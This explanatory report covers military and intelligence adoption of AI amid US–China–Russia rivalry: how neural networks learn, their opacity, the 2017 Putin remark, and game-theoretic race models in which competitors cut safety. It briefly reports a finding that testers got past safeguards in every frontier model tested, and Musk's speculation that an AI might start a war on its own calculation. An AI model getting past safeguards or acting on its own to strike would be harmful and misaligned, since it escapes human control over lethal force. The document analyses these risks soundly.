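# Military and intelligence use of AI in an arms race, and how well the systems are understood

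## The agencies, the kinds of AI, and three ways of understanding a system

The armed forces and intelligence agencies of the United States are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) quickly, and their leaders cite rivalry with China and Russia as a main reason. The software ranges from chatbots that draft memos to systems that pick out vehicles in satellite pictures and help officers decide which ones to strike. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, reports that the president asked Congress for $58.5 billion in AI-related defence investment for the 2027 budget year. Many people call the rivalry an arms race, meaning that each side hurries because it fears the other will get ahead. Much of the debate is about whether the people who build, test and use these systems understand them well enough to hand this work over to them.

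### The agencies and the companies

The US Department of Defense is known as the Pentagon, after its headquarters. Since September 2025 it has also used the name Department of War under an executive order, but formally changing its name would require an act of Congress.

The Pentagon's AI office is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO. CDAO's *Organization* describes the office's mission as accelerating the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield". Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered its creation in December 2021 and had it report directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 a later deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, moved it down a level, under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025)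 calls the move an effective demotion. Supporters of the move said it would bring research and fielding closer together. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run CDAO's predecessor, thought the troops would conclude that AI was not a priority.

In November 2026 CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after a September 2026 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the new term covers exactly what US law already calls AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability, but the order uses the term for the same technology as before. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about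 DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website named only its two most senior officials, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running its best-known programme, the Maven Smart System.

Three intelligence agencies also matter here. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is a civilian body outside the Pentagon. It lists its jobs as collecting and analysing foreign intelligence, and carrying out covert action when the president directs; it does not recommend policy. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts electronic communications, and its head also commands the military's cyber forces. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that the agency was rebuilding itself around five centres, one of them for AI. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA)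 works with satellite pictures and maps. NGA's *About the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency* describes it as both a combat support agency of the Pentagon and a principal member of the intelligence community.

The agencies all depend on private companies for the most capable models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, xAI makes Grok and Anthropic makes Claude. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the Maven Smart System. In July 2025 four US AI companies, including Anthropic, signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on the use of Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon has ordered the company's products removed from Pentagon systems.

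### How a neural network learns

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, whereas a neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, set by training on data. Almost all the systems relevant to this report contain a neural network.

Suppose engineers want a program that sorts aerial photographs of single vehicles into tanks, trucks and cars. They gather 10,000 photographs, and people label each one. Each photograph is a grid of 64 by 64 grey dots, which the computer treats as a list of 4,096 brightness values. A very simple network multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. It does this 100 times, with different weights each time. Then it combines the 100 results, using 300 more weights, into three scores, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network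 has 409,900 weights in all. Working classifiers use the same principle, but with a cleverer layout and usually millions of weights.

At the start the weights are random and the answers are worthless. Say the network gives a photograph of a tank a probability of only 0.30 of being a tank. The training program turns that into a penalty, the loss:

L = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. For p = 0.30 the loss is about 1.20, and for p = 1 it would be zero. Calculus then yields, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

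new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

The symbol η stands for the step size. If η is 0.1 and the rate for one weight is −0.2, that weight goes up by 0.02. After the program adjusts all 409,900 weights, the same photograph might get a probability of 0.34 and a loss of 1.08. The program then goes on to the next photographs and passes through the whole collection many times. At the end, the engineers measure how often the network is right on photographs they kept out of training.

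Nobody writes down what a tank looks like. Any pattern that separates tanks from trucks in those 10,000 photographs can end up in the weights, including patterns that nobody had in mind. If most of the tanks stood on bright sand, the system may rely largely on the brightness of the ground. The held-back photographs would not reveal this if they came from the same desert. Reading the weights would not reveal it either, because they are 409,900 numbers with no explanation of what they mean. Researchers call this difficulty opacity.

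A language model is a neural network trained on text. For the first stage of training, engineers cut an enormous body of writing into short pieces, roughly words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to make the piece that came next more likely. Further training rewards answers that people rate highly or that pass a computer's check, until the model answers questions and follows instructions. To write, the program picks a next piece from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers. When engineers connect the model to search engines, databases or other software, it can also carry out long tasks.

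The vehicle classifier is easier to judge than a language model, mainly because of the answers each can give. The classifier has only three possible answers, and every test photograph has a right one, so its mistakes are easy to count. When an analyst asks a language model about a foreign government's intentions, it can give any number of replies, and experts may disagree about which are good.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The US government also has a narrower category, the "covered frontier model". Under Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA decides which models qualify after classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model can therefore qualify without anyone having measured how reliable it is at tasks such as summarising a report.

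### Four uses

Office work is probably the largest use by number of people, and includes drafting, summarising, personnel records, maintenance schedules and supply. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an internal website that gives its staff access to commercial language models. It began with Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). A less visible example is supply, where the Defense Logistics Agency wants software that predicts a shortage early enough to order the part. Some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, make and deliver, according to the agency's information chief, quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*. A bad prediction costs money and may ground an aircraft, but people usually have time to notice it.

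Intelligence analysts work out what is happening somewhere from scattered and partly unreliable information. The CIA plans to put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*. Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, said that these would help draft and edit judgments and would sort incoming material for people to review, while analysts would still do the thinking. Analysts at the NGA work mostly with pictures and use the Maven Smart System to find, identify and track objects in them, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. An error in this kind of work can pass through a draft, an edited report and a briefing before anyone acts on it.

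The Maven software also serves the third use, decision support in targeting. A decision-support system gathers data and recommends options to a person who makes the formal decision. In targeting, it helps with the steps from detecting an object to striking it and assessing the result, which the military calls the targeting cycle or kill chain. Maven grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 with drone footage and satellite pictures. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon insists in its strategy documents that commanders and other authorised people remain responsible for decisions.

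Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain a neural network. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried on its ships for more than forty years, can automatically detect and fire at an incoming missile using radar and hand-written rules. The newer concern is about weapons that rely on trained neural networks to distinguish between kinds of objects in cluttered places where civilians live. Anthropic said in February 2026 that frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used to direct such weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

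The formal difference between decision support and autonomy is whether a person approves the attack, but the line is less clear in practice. An officer with an hour to study one recommendation can examine it far more closely than an officer with a hundred recommendations and twenty seconds for each, yet both are using a decision-support system.

### Three kinds of understanding

Whether anyone "understands" a system like this depends on who is asking and what they need to do. The maker may know why a model gives an output. In the vehicle example, that would mean being able to show that the network answered "tank" because of the turret and the gun, and not the sand. Many people in the industry worry about this kind of understanding. La Nación's *Qué significa la advertencia de la CIA sobre la IA* describes an open letter in which 1,346 employees of leading AI companies warned that progress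 could outpace people's ability to understand, audit and control the models. They did not claim that people had already lost control.

Without any of that, a tester can still know a great deal about how often a system fails and under what conditions. A system might, for example, misidentify 3 photographs in 100 in clear weather and 20 in 100 in fog. The UK's AI Security Institute works largely in this way when it tests the safeguards of frontier models. In December 2025, as Harris and Cho recount, it reported that the safeguards were improving but that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The institute could establish this by getting past the safeguards, without having to explain the models' weights.

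The user, who may be an operator at a screen, an analyst or a senior official, has to know when to rely on the output and when to overrule it. Some of this knowledge comes from the tester, provided that results such as the system's performance in fog reach the operator before the system is used in fog. Some comes from experience with the system. The senior official has the hardest position. *AI and expertise*, an article in a CIA journal by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to people who can look where they cannot. An official who reads an assessment has always had to trust an analyst. If the analyst relied on a language model, the official is trusting the model too, perhaps without knowing it.

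Medicine shows that one kind of understanding can exist without another. Psychiatrists have given lithium to patients with bipolar disorder since 1949, but the maker's kind of knowledge is still poor, because researchers disagree about how the drug works in the brain. Testers know a lot, since randomised trials have shown that patients who take it relapse less often. Doctors, as users, also know a lot. They measure the level in the blood, because an effective dose is not far below a poisonous one, and they warn patients that dehydration or ibuprofen can raise the level.

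Conversely, researchers can understand how a drug works without knowing whether it is safe. Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib blocked a particular protein and so raised "good" cholesterol, as expected. But in 2006 the company stopped a trial of about 15,000 patients because more of them were dying on the drug than on the comparison treatment.

Testing is a weaker guide to military AI than to medicines in some respects. Lithium stays the same from year to year, but companies replace their AI models every few months, and test results for an old model may reveal little about the new one. An enemy will also try to make test results unreliable by using camouflage or false data, whereas a disease doesn't deliberately evade a drug. Drug trials are a good guide for patients who resemble those in the trial, but a war can produce conditions that no tester thought to include. Understanding the mechanism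 would be much more useful in those conditions, because it might allow someone to predict a failure that nobody has yet seen.

The four uses also depend on different people's understanding of the system. A clerk who asks for a summary can check it against the original, so a careful user can make up for much of what the tester and the maker don't understand. The user of an autonomous weapon has to exercise judgment before activating it, and nobody is there to overrule it at the moment of attack, so far more depends on the tester and the maker. The question is therefore who needs to understand a system, and how well, for a given use, and whether the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have that understanding.

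## What Putin said about AI in 2017

On 1 September 2017, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, told schoolchildren that AI was the future of all humankind. He added, in the usual translation, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." This became the most famous sentence about an AI race. In context it sounds more like part of a careers talk than a declaration of intent, and it was a poor guide to what Russia did next.

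### The lesson in Yaroslavl

Putin marks the start of the Russian school year, on 1 September, by visiting a school. In 2017 he gave a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl, north-east of Moscow. According to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), organisers expected more than a million children to watch online. The children saw videos about nuclear icebreakers, a space launch centre and telemedicine, and Putin urged them to choose a profession early. *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren* (Sherwin, 2017) quotes Alexander Baunov, an analyst at the Carnegie think tank in Moscow, who had no doubt that the visit was part of Putin's campaign for the March 2018 presidential election.

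Putin's opening remarks, as published by the Kremlin, do not mention AI. In the closest passage, about competition, he told the children that some countries had far more people than Russia, or better technology, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He added that he meant competitors, not enemies. The main lecture filled the first half hour, Sherwin reports, and Putin also took questions, so he probably made the AI remark later in the lesson, in conversation with students. RIA News' *President of Russia* (2017) had announced a separate talk with participants in a careers forum that day, but the state-funded broadcaster RT, in *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'* (2017), and the US news site GantNews both place the remark in the open lesson.

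The quotations website Quotewise gives the start of the Russian sentence as "Тот, кто станет лидером в этой сфере", or "the one who becomes the leader in this sphere". The Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler of the world'* (2017) follows this almost word for word. RT's version differs trivially, with "whoever" instead of "the one who" and "will become" instead of "will be". The agency's own summary of Putin's claim, that whoever "reaches a breakthrough" will come to dominate the world, is further from the Russian. A breakthrough is a single event that might settle the contest for good, whereas someone can always overtake a leader.

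Just before this sentence, Putin said that AI brings colossal opportunities and also threats that are hard to predict "today". The Associated Press translated "today" as "now", and RT omitted it. The headlines left out the threats.

They also left out Putin's statements that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and that if Russia came to lead in AI it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it does with nuclear technology. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, cited these lines to counter the more sensational outlets, which had reported a Russian plan to take over the world with AI. The promise is less generous than it sounds, because Russia's nuclear sharing consists mostly of selling power stations and fuel under long contracts, and excludes its warheads. On that model, other countries could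 expect to buy AI from Russia.

Putin also talked about war, predicting that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had lost would have no choice but to surrender. The Moscow Times' *After Putin's AI Comments, Elon Musk Imagines World War III* (2017) adds that he wanted Russia to start work at once to avoid ending up at "the back of the line". That phrase fits a president who thinks his country is behind better than one announcing a bid for world rule.

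### How Americans used the remark

Within days, people were taking the sentence out of context. Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* reported that the country that mastered AI would also be the "leader in military might", which is not in the quotations. The defence news site The War Zone noted in *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that Putin had not been speaking specifically about military AI, but spent most of the article on it. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that an AI might start that war itself, if it calculated that striking first was the most likely way to win.

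Foreign policy specialists also took the remark seriously. Four days after the lesson, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the commentary *Putin and Musk are right* (2017). It said that no head of state had stated the idea so frankly before, but that security leaders in the United States and China increasingly shared it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz opened *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) with the quotation and credited Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

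The remark probably did not cause the Pentagon's interest in AI, which came first. Project Maven had begun in April 2017. The War Zone describes an older effort, the Third Offset Strategy, which was meant to keep US forces ahead through technology as their numbers shrank. In August, the US Air Force had asked companies for AI that could help the crews of light attack planes find targets, and was willing to consider systems that would decide for themselves whether to fire.

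*International and Social Consequences of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a working paper in Russian by Karelov, Karlyuk and colleagues (2018), describes 2018 as the turning point in Washington and gives Putin no particular role. That year Jim Mattis, then defense secretary, urged President Trump to adopt a national AI strategy, and in July the White House put AI first among its technology priorities for research budgets. The paper attributes these moves mainly to the worldwide spread of precision weapons and other technologies behind American superiority, and says the Pentagon was betting on AI to restore its lead.

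The remark was useful to Americans mostly as a slogan for a view many of them already held, and it still is. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* uses it to introduce a discussion of global rivalry that singles out the United States and China.

### What Russia did

Putin was probably not describing a Russian plan, since there doesn't seem to have been one. In May 2017, less than four months before the lesson, he had approved a strategy for Russia's "information society" up to 2030. Lyubimov and Maistrenko (2023) point out in *Prospects for Artificial Intelligence in Russia and Abroad* that this strategy mentions AI only in a list of technologies, with no concrete plan for developing it. Putin did not approve a national AI strategy until 10 October 2019. Japan, Canada, Singapore and China had produced theirs in 2017, and Karelov and colleagues count Britain, Germany, France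 and about a dozen more by the summer of 2018.

The 2019 strategy is also much more modest than the famous sentence. It warns that if Russia adopts AI more slowly than other countries, the country will fall behind technologically and then in every field where those others use AI.

They had reason to worry, because Russia accounted for only 2.5% of the world's research and development spending in 2021, against 25.5% for China and 24.5% for the United States, according to Pankova and Gusarova (2022) in *Global Innovation and Digital Expansion*. Those figures cover all research, and the gap in AI alone seems to have been far wider. Lyubimov and Maistrenko cite an estimate that China spent 350 times as much on AI as Russia in 2020, although any such number depends heavily on what each country counts as AI. Lyubimov and Maistrenko also expected no rapid breakthroughs in Russia's use of AI over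 the following decade, partly because Russian companies were reluctant to buy it.

Russia has its own language models. At a Moscow conference in 2025, Putin toured an exhibition that included assistants built on GigaChat, from the bank Sber, and Alice AI, from the internet company Yandex. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*, he said that more nuclear power would let Russia keep expanding its computing capacity for AI. But neither model ranks with the best American or Chinese ones, and Russia is shorter of advanced chips than of electricity. It cannot make the chips that companies use to train large models, and American and allied export controls have made them hard for it to buy since 2022. In the 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence as the New Geopolitics*, the Russian scholar Ilyinsky treats the contest between the United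 States and China as the one that will shape the digital future, and studies Russia's strategy alongside those of India and Brazil.

Putin's later statements fit this weaker position. In 2017 he had said that nobody should have a monopoly. In November 2023 he objected to a particular one, calling the dominance of foreign AI in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible", the Associated Press reported. He complained that models trained on Western data reflected Western ethics and policies. At a meeting of the Valdai discussion club he said that Russia needed "sovereign AI" because most AI platforms were foreign, according to a summary by HSE, a Moscow university. The old ambition returned in RT's *Putin calls for Russia to become AI leader* (2024), where he compared AI to nuclear fission. In October 2025 he again warned of "rather serious risks" from information technology, including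 AI, according to Interfax's *AI development unlocks new opportunities for economic growth, while bearing serious risks* (2025). Most of these statements express a much more modest aim than ruling the world, which is to avoid depending on other countries' AI, and that is reasonable for a country in Russia's position.

### Would the leader in AI rule the world?

Putin's claim that the leader in AI would rule the world could be right despite Russia's weakness, since the leader could be someone else. But the leader would have to stay ahead even though rivals can copy, buy or steal its technology. It would also have to turn better models into stronger armed forces or a much richer economy, and the resulting advantage would have to be big enough to coerce countries with nuclear weapons.

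Putin's own comparison, nuclear weapons, gives little support to the idea that the country leading in a technology will rule the world. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This gave it a good deal of influence, but the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

AI is also more like electricity than like a bomb. Karelov and colleagues compare it to electricity because both can raise efficiency in almost every industry. Such technologies are hard for one country to keep to itself. Michael Faraday showed in London in 1831 how to generate a current with a magnet, yet by the early twentieth century German and American companies dominated the electrical industry. Much of the benefit went to manufacturers that rebuilt their factories around electric motors. Spending the most on research does not guarantee success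 either. China overtook the United States in total research spending in 2021, by Pankova and Gusarova's figures, but ranked 12th in that year's Global Innovation Index, while the United States ranked third.

For armed forces, the delay between having a model and using it can matter more than a lead in developing models. Suppose that country A's best model is always one year ahead of country B's, but A takes four years to test, buy and install a model in its units, while B takes two. In 2030, A's soldiers will be using A's model from 2026, while B's soldiers will be using B's model from 2028, which is as good as A's from 2027. B's soldiers will therefore have a model one year ahead of the one A's soldiers are using. B may also have skipped tests that A carried out, in which case its soldiers will understand their more capable system less well. Some useful military AI, such as the partly autonomous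 drones that Russia uses in Ukraine, does not need a frontier model.

A country that is ahead for only a few years can still win a war in that time. Precision weapons eventually spread, but before they did, they helped the United States and its allies defeat Iraq's army in six weeks in 1991.

The best argument for Putin's claim is that AI may differ from electricity in that it can help to improve itself. Meyer connects the remark with the fears of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and of Musk that the step to superintelligence might come so fast that it left every competing project far behind. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, a lead of a few months could grow, and rivals could not catch up by copying last year's model. Even then, the leader would need chips, power stations and factories, which it could not build as fast as it wrote software. It would also still face its rivals' nuclear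 missiles. Many military people take seriously the idea that AI could remove this threat too, by letting one side act faster than the other could respond, according to Karelov and colleagues, who call the idea unproven. To be confident of it, a government would have to trust its AI to find nearly every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, without being able to run a realistic test beforehand.

I would not expect uncertainty of this kind to slow anyone down.

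Karelov and colleagues predicted in 2018 that the race would eventually sustain itself, and that governments would need a long time to overcome its momentum even if AI proved much less powerful than they had hoped.

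## Does an arms race push states to deploy AI early?

An arms race can begin without either side wanting one. Suppose country A buys software that helps its officers find targets faster, and intends to use it only for defence. The software would be just as useful in an attack, and country B can't be sure of A's intentions, so B buys something similar. A now faces a more capable neighbour and buys more. Both have spent money without becoming safer. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure and lead them to respond.

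John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* is still the standard account. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition fits military AI well. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images don't show what software a destroyer carries, what the software is for, or whether anyone has tested it. A cautious government will therefore tend to assume that its rival's software works.

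The dilemma explains why states buy AI, but not why they would field it before it is ready. An arms race gives them a reason to do that only if making AI safe takes extra time.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this trade-off. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

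A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), the leader's chance of success multiplied by what that success is worth to the loser. Overtaking pays only if

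s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It therefore chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1, which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give for the top team.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safer level of 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is better for it than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it would get by losing. If enmity rises to 0.8, the follower minds losing more, so the leader's safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%, even though the leader's capability and attitude to risk haven't changed.

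In the paper's model, the kind of information intelligence agencies gather can make disaster more likely, because teams that can see how close the race is have more reason to cut corners. For two teams with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and about 42% if both teams know both.

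The model makes the strong assumptions that the race has one finishing line and one winner, that a disaster hurts all the teams equally, and that each team chooses its safety level only once. In practice, armed forces field many systems over decades. A country that comes second with a new kind of drone still gets the drone, perhaps a year later, and can repair or withdraw a bad one. When a targeting program fails, the harm falls mostly on the side using it and on civilians near the target. So the model can't predict how often the Pentagon will cut a test short. It does show how caution can put a narrow lead over a hostile rival at risk, even if the leader would prefer to be careful.

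### Newer models and an experiment

More recent models let competitors change their behaviour over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances separately. The further the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research, the greater the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If this risk is high enough, the firms hold back and racing is not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would do better by changing its behaviour. If the risk is low, they race, and two tied firms can't hold back permanently. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible.

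This is bad news because most military AI poses less extreme risks. A faulty targeting program could kill hundreds of people without threatening the survival of the government that fielded it. The model implies that competitors will keep taking risks of that size.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also notes Fudenberg and Koh's result that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding, but the teams in their model choose only once. Competitors who hold back year after year need some way to see that the other side is holding back too. Military rivalry is more like this repeated case, so secrecy probably does more harm than good.

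*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that a first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment, but that firms sometimes wait too long because they hope to learn from a rival's experiments. An army can likewise delay deployment to see which drones fail in another country's war.

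There is less evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also added to the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. For players who always chose unsafe development, this risk reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

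The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter, but neither prediction held up. In a later, exploratory analysis, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's previous move. In the fullest statistical model, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80%. Despite the paper's title, falling behind had a weaker effect, which was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The players were individuals in a short game, not defence ministries, but they behaved much as one would expect from the security dilemma.

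### What China is doing

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) divides its modernisation into three overlapping stages: mechanisation, "informatisation" (networks and data) and "intelligentisation" (the use of AI and related technologies in war). China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the PLA in 2017 to speed up the third. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes a Chinese general who called intelligentisation a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. But Bresnick also found that the PLA had not published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentised war, and that it kept its definitions vague.

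PLA doctrine aims to paralyse an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that let its forces work together, and AI is supposed to help find the weak points. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Xi again told the PLA to expand its use of unmanned and intelligent technologies and build an "intelligent military system". Xi also asked for rigorous testing under combat-like conditions.

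The best public evidence of what the PLA wants to buy comes from its own tenders. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In one, the PLA asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for detecting US ships and submarines, choosing targets, and making and spotting deepfakes. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months.

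Those deadlines suit cheap experiments, so they may not be a sign of haste, and Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons among the tenders. The PLA can learn from a six-month prototype that fails without spending much. It would be much more worrying if a prototype went straight into combat units. The tenders don't show whether that happens, which projects worked, or which ones the PLA adopted.

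By late 2026, China's best models were some months behind those of the United States. Probasco and colleagues warn that the American lead doesn't guarantee that the US military will be better at using AI. The PLA can already ask its suppliers for models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, and it is seeking American-designed chips.

Chinese specialists have long had doubts about military AI. Bresnick reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles to its use. The writers included PLA officers, defence industry engineers and academics. Most thought the United States was ahead. Many worried that commanders would not trust recommendations that nobody could explain, or that a network would fail when conditions changed. China hasn't fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training, and some of its military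 records are still on paper. Some writers also criticised the PLA's standards and testing.

American officials voice many of the same worries, but most of the worried people on both sides still want to develop military AI. The Chinese authors feared that it would encourage arms racing and pre-emptive strikes, but they appeared to favour developing it as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war. Nearly all of them wrote before ChatGPT, so their views on today's language models may differ.

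In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders*, Lim (2026) searched the PLA's official newspaper. The number of articles stating that human commanders keep final authority over operations that use AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI as a whole grew somewhat less proportionally, from 967 articles to 2,513. These are keyword counts from a newspaper that prints only what the leadership authorises, so they reflect the official line rather than what officers believe. Other official writing is more favourable to automation. In August 2026 the Ukrainian news site InternetUA described an article in the journal *China Military Science* by a major general who heads a PLA engineering university. The general wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time.

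The PLA's interest in AI comes only partly from rivalry with the United States. According to both Probasco and colleagues and The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, its leaders distrust their officers' judgment and hope that decision-support software will compensate for it. Lim connects this with Xi's purges. By January 2026, five of the six men Xi appointed to the top military commission in 2022 were gone, including the last two with substantial operational experience. A leader who wants software because he distrusts his generals would still have a reason to hurry if the United States stopped competing.

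### Is it an arms race?

Several scholars think "arms race" is the wrong term. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, has made the most detailed case, which *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises. He notes that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon that anyone can count, and that military spending on it has grown far more slowly than spending in real arms races. He thinks the competition looks more like an ordinary security dilemma. The ethicist Heather Roff argued in 2019 that the label misdescribes a competition spread across whole economies, and that using it could make the rivalry worse.

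Scharre's point about spending is weaker now that the US president has requested $58.5 billion for 2027. The point about general-purpose technology is sound, but it applies better to AI as a whole than to its military uses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that scholars tend to make this distinction, rejecting the term "arms race" for AI in general but accepting that a wider technology race could include one in military applications.

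What governments believe about their rivals matters more for early deployment than whether the competition is called an arms race. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961 US intelligence concluded that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union responded with its own build-up.

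Beliefs about AI already influence policy in this way. Putin's remark about ruling the world became a slogan for these beliefs, and the Pentagon now treats slowness as the greater risk. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians and companies cite the race as a reason to regulate less. Vice President JD Vance, for example, said that in a world of "weaponized AI" only American leadership could "safeguard American AI". In an earlier report, CSET found that Chinese experts often cite the American lead as a reason to speed up. CSET advised US commanders to weigh each system's drawbacks before racing to build it, but couldn't say whether China would respond to American restraint.

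Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race might itself undermine cooperation on responsible AI, a concern that Fernández Domingos and Han also cite. Their warning applies even if Scharre is right, because an official who believes there is a race will shorten the tests, and a rival who hears about it will have a real reason to worry.

### Does competition reward testing?

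An unreliable system is not much of an advantage, so most of these models are partly wrong about weapons when they assume that safety work slows a competitor down without helping it win. Officers will ignore a program if they expect it to misidentify targets, and will waste missiles if they don't know about the problem. Some of the Chinese writers in Bresnick's study warned that untrustworthy AI might be less effective in war. If so, rivalry also gives each side a reason to test its systems.

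A small change to the Armstrong model can take account of this. In the original, the loser gets nothing if the winner's AI fails, because the disaster hits everyone. But an army does rather well if its enemy fields a faulty system. Call the loser's payoff in that case g. The follower's expected payoff from staying behind is then s(1 − e) + (1 − s)g, and the leader's safety level becomes

s = (Δ + g) / (e + g)

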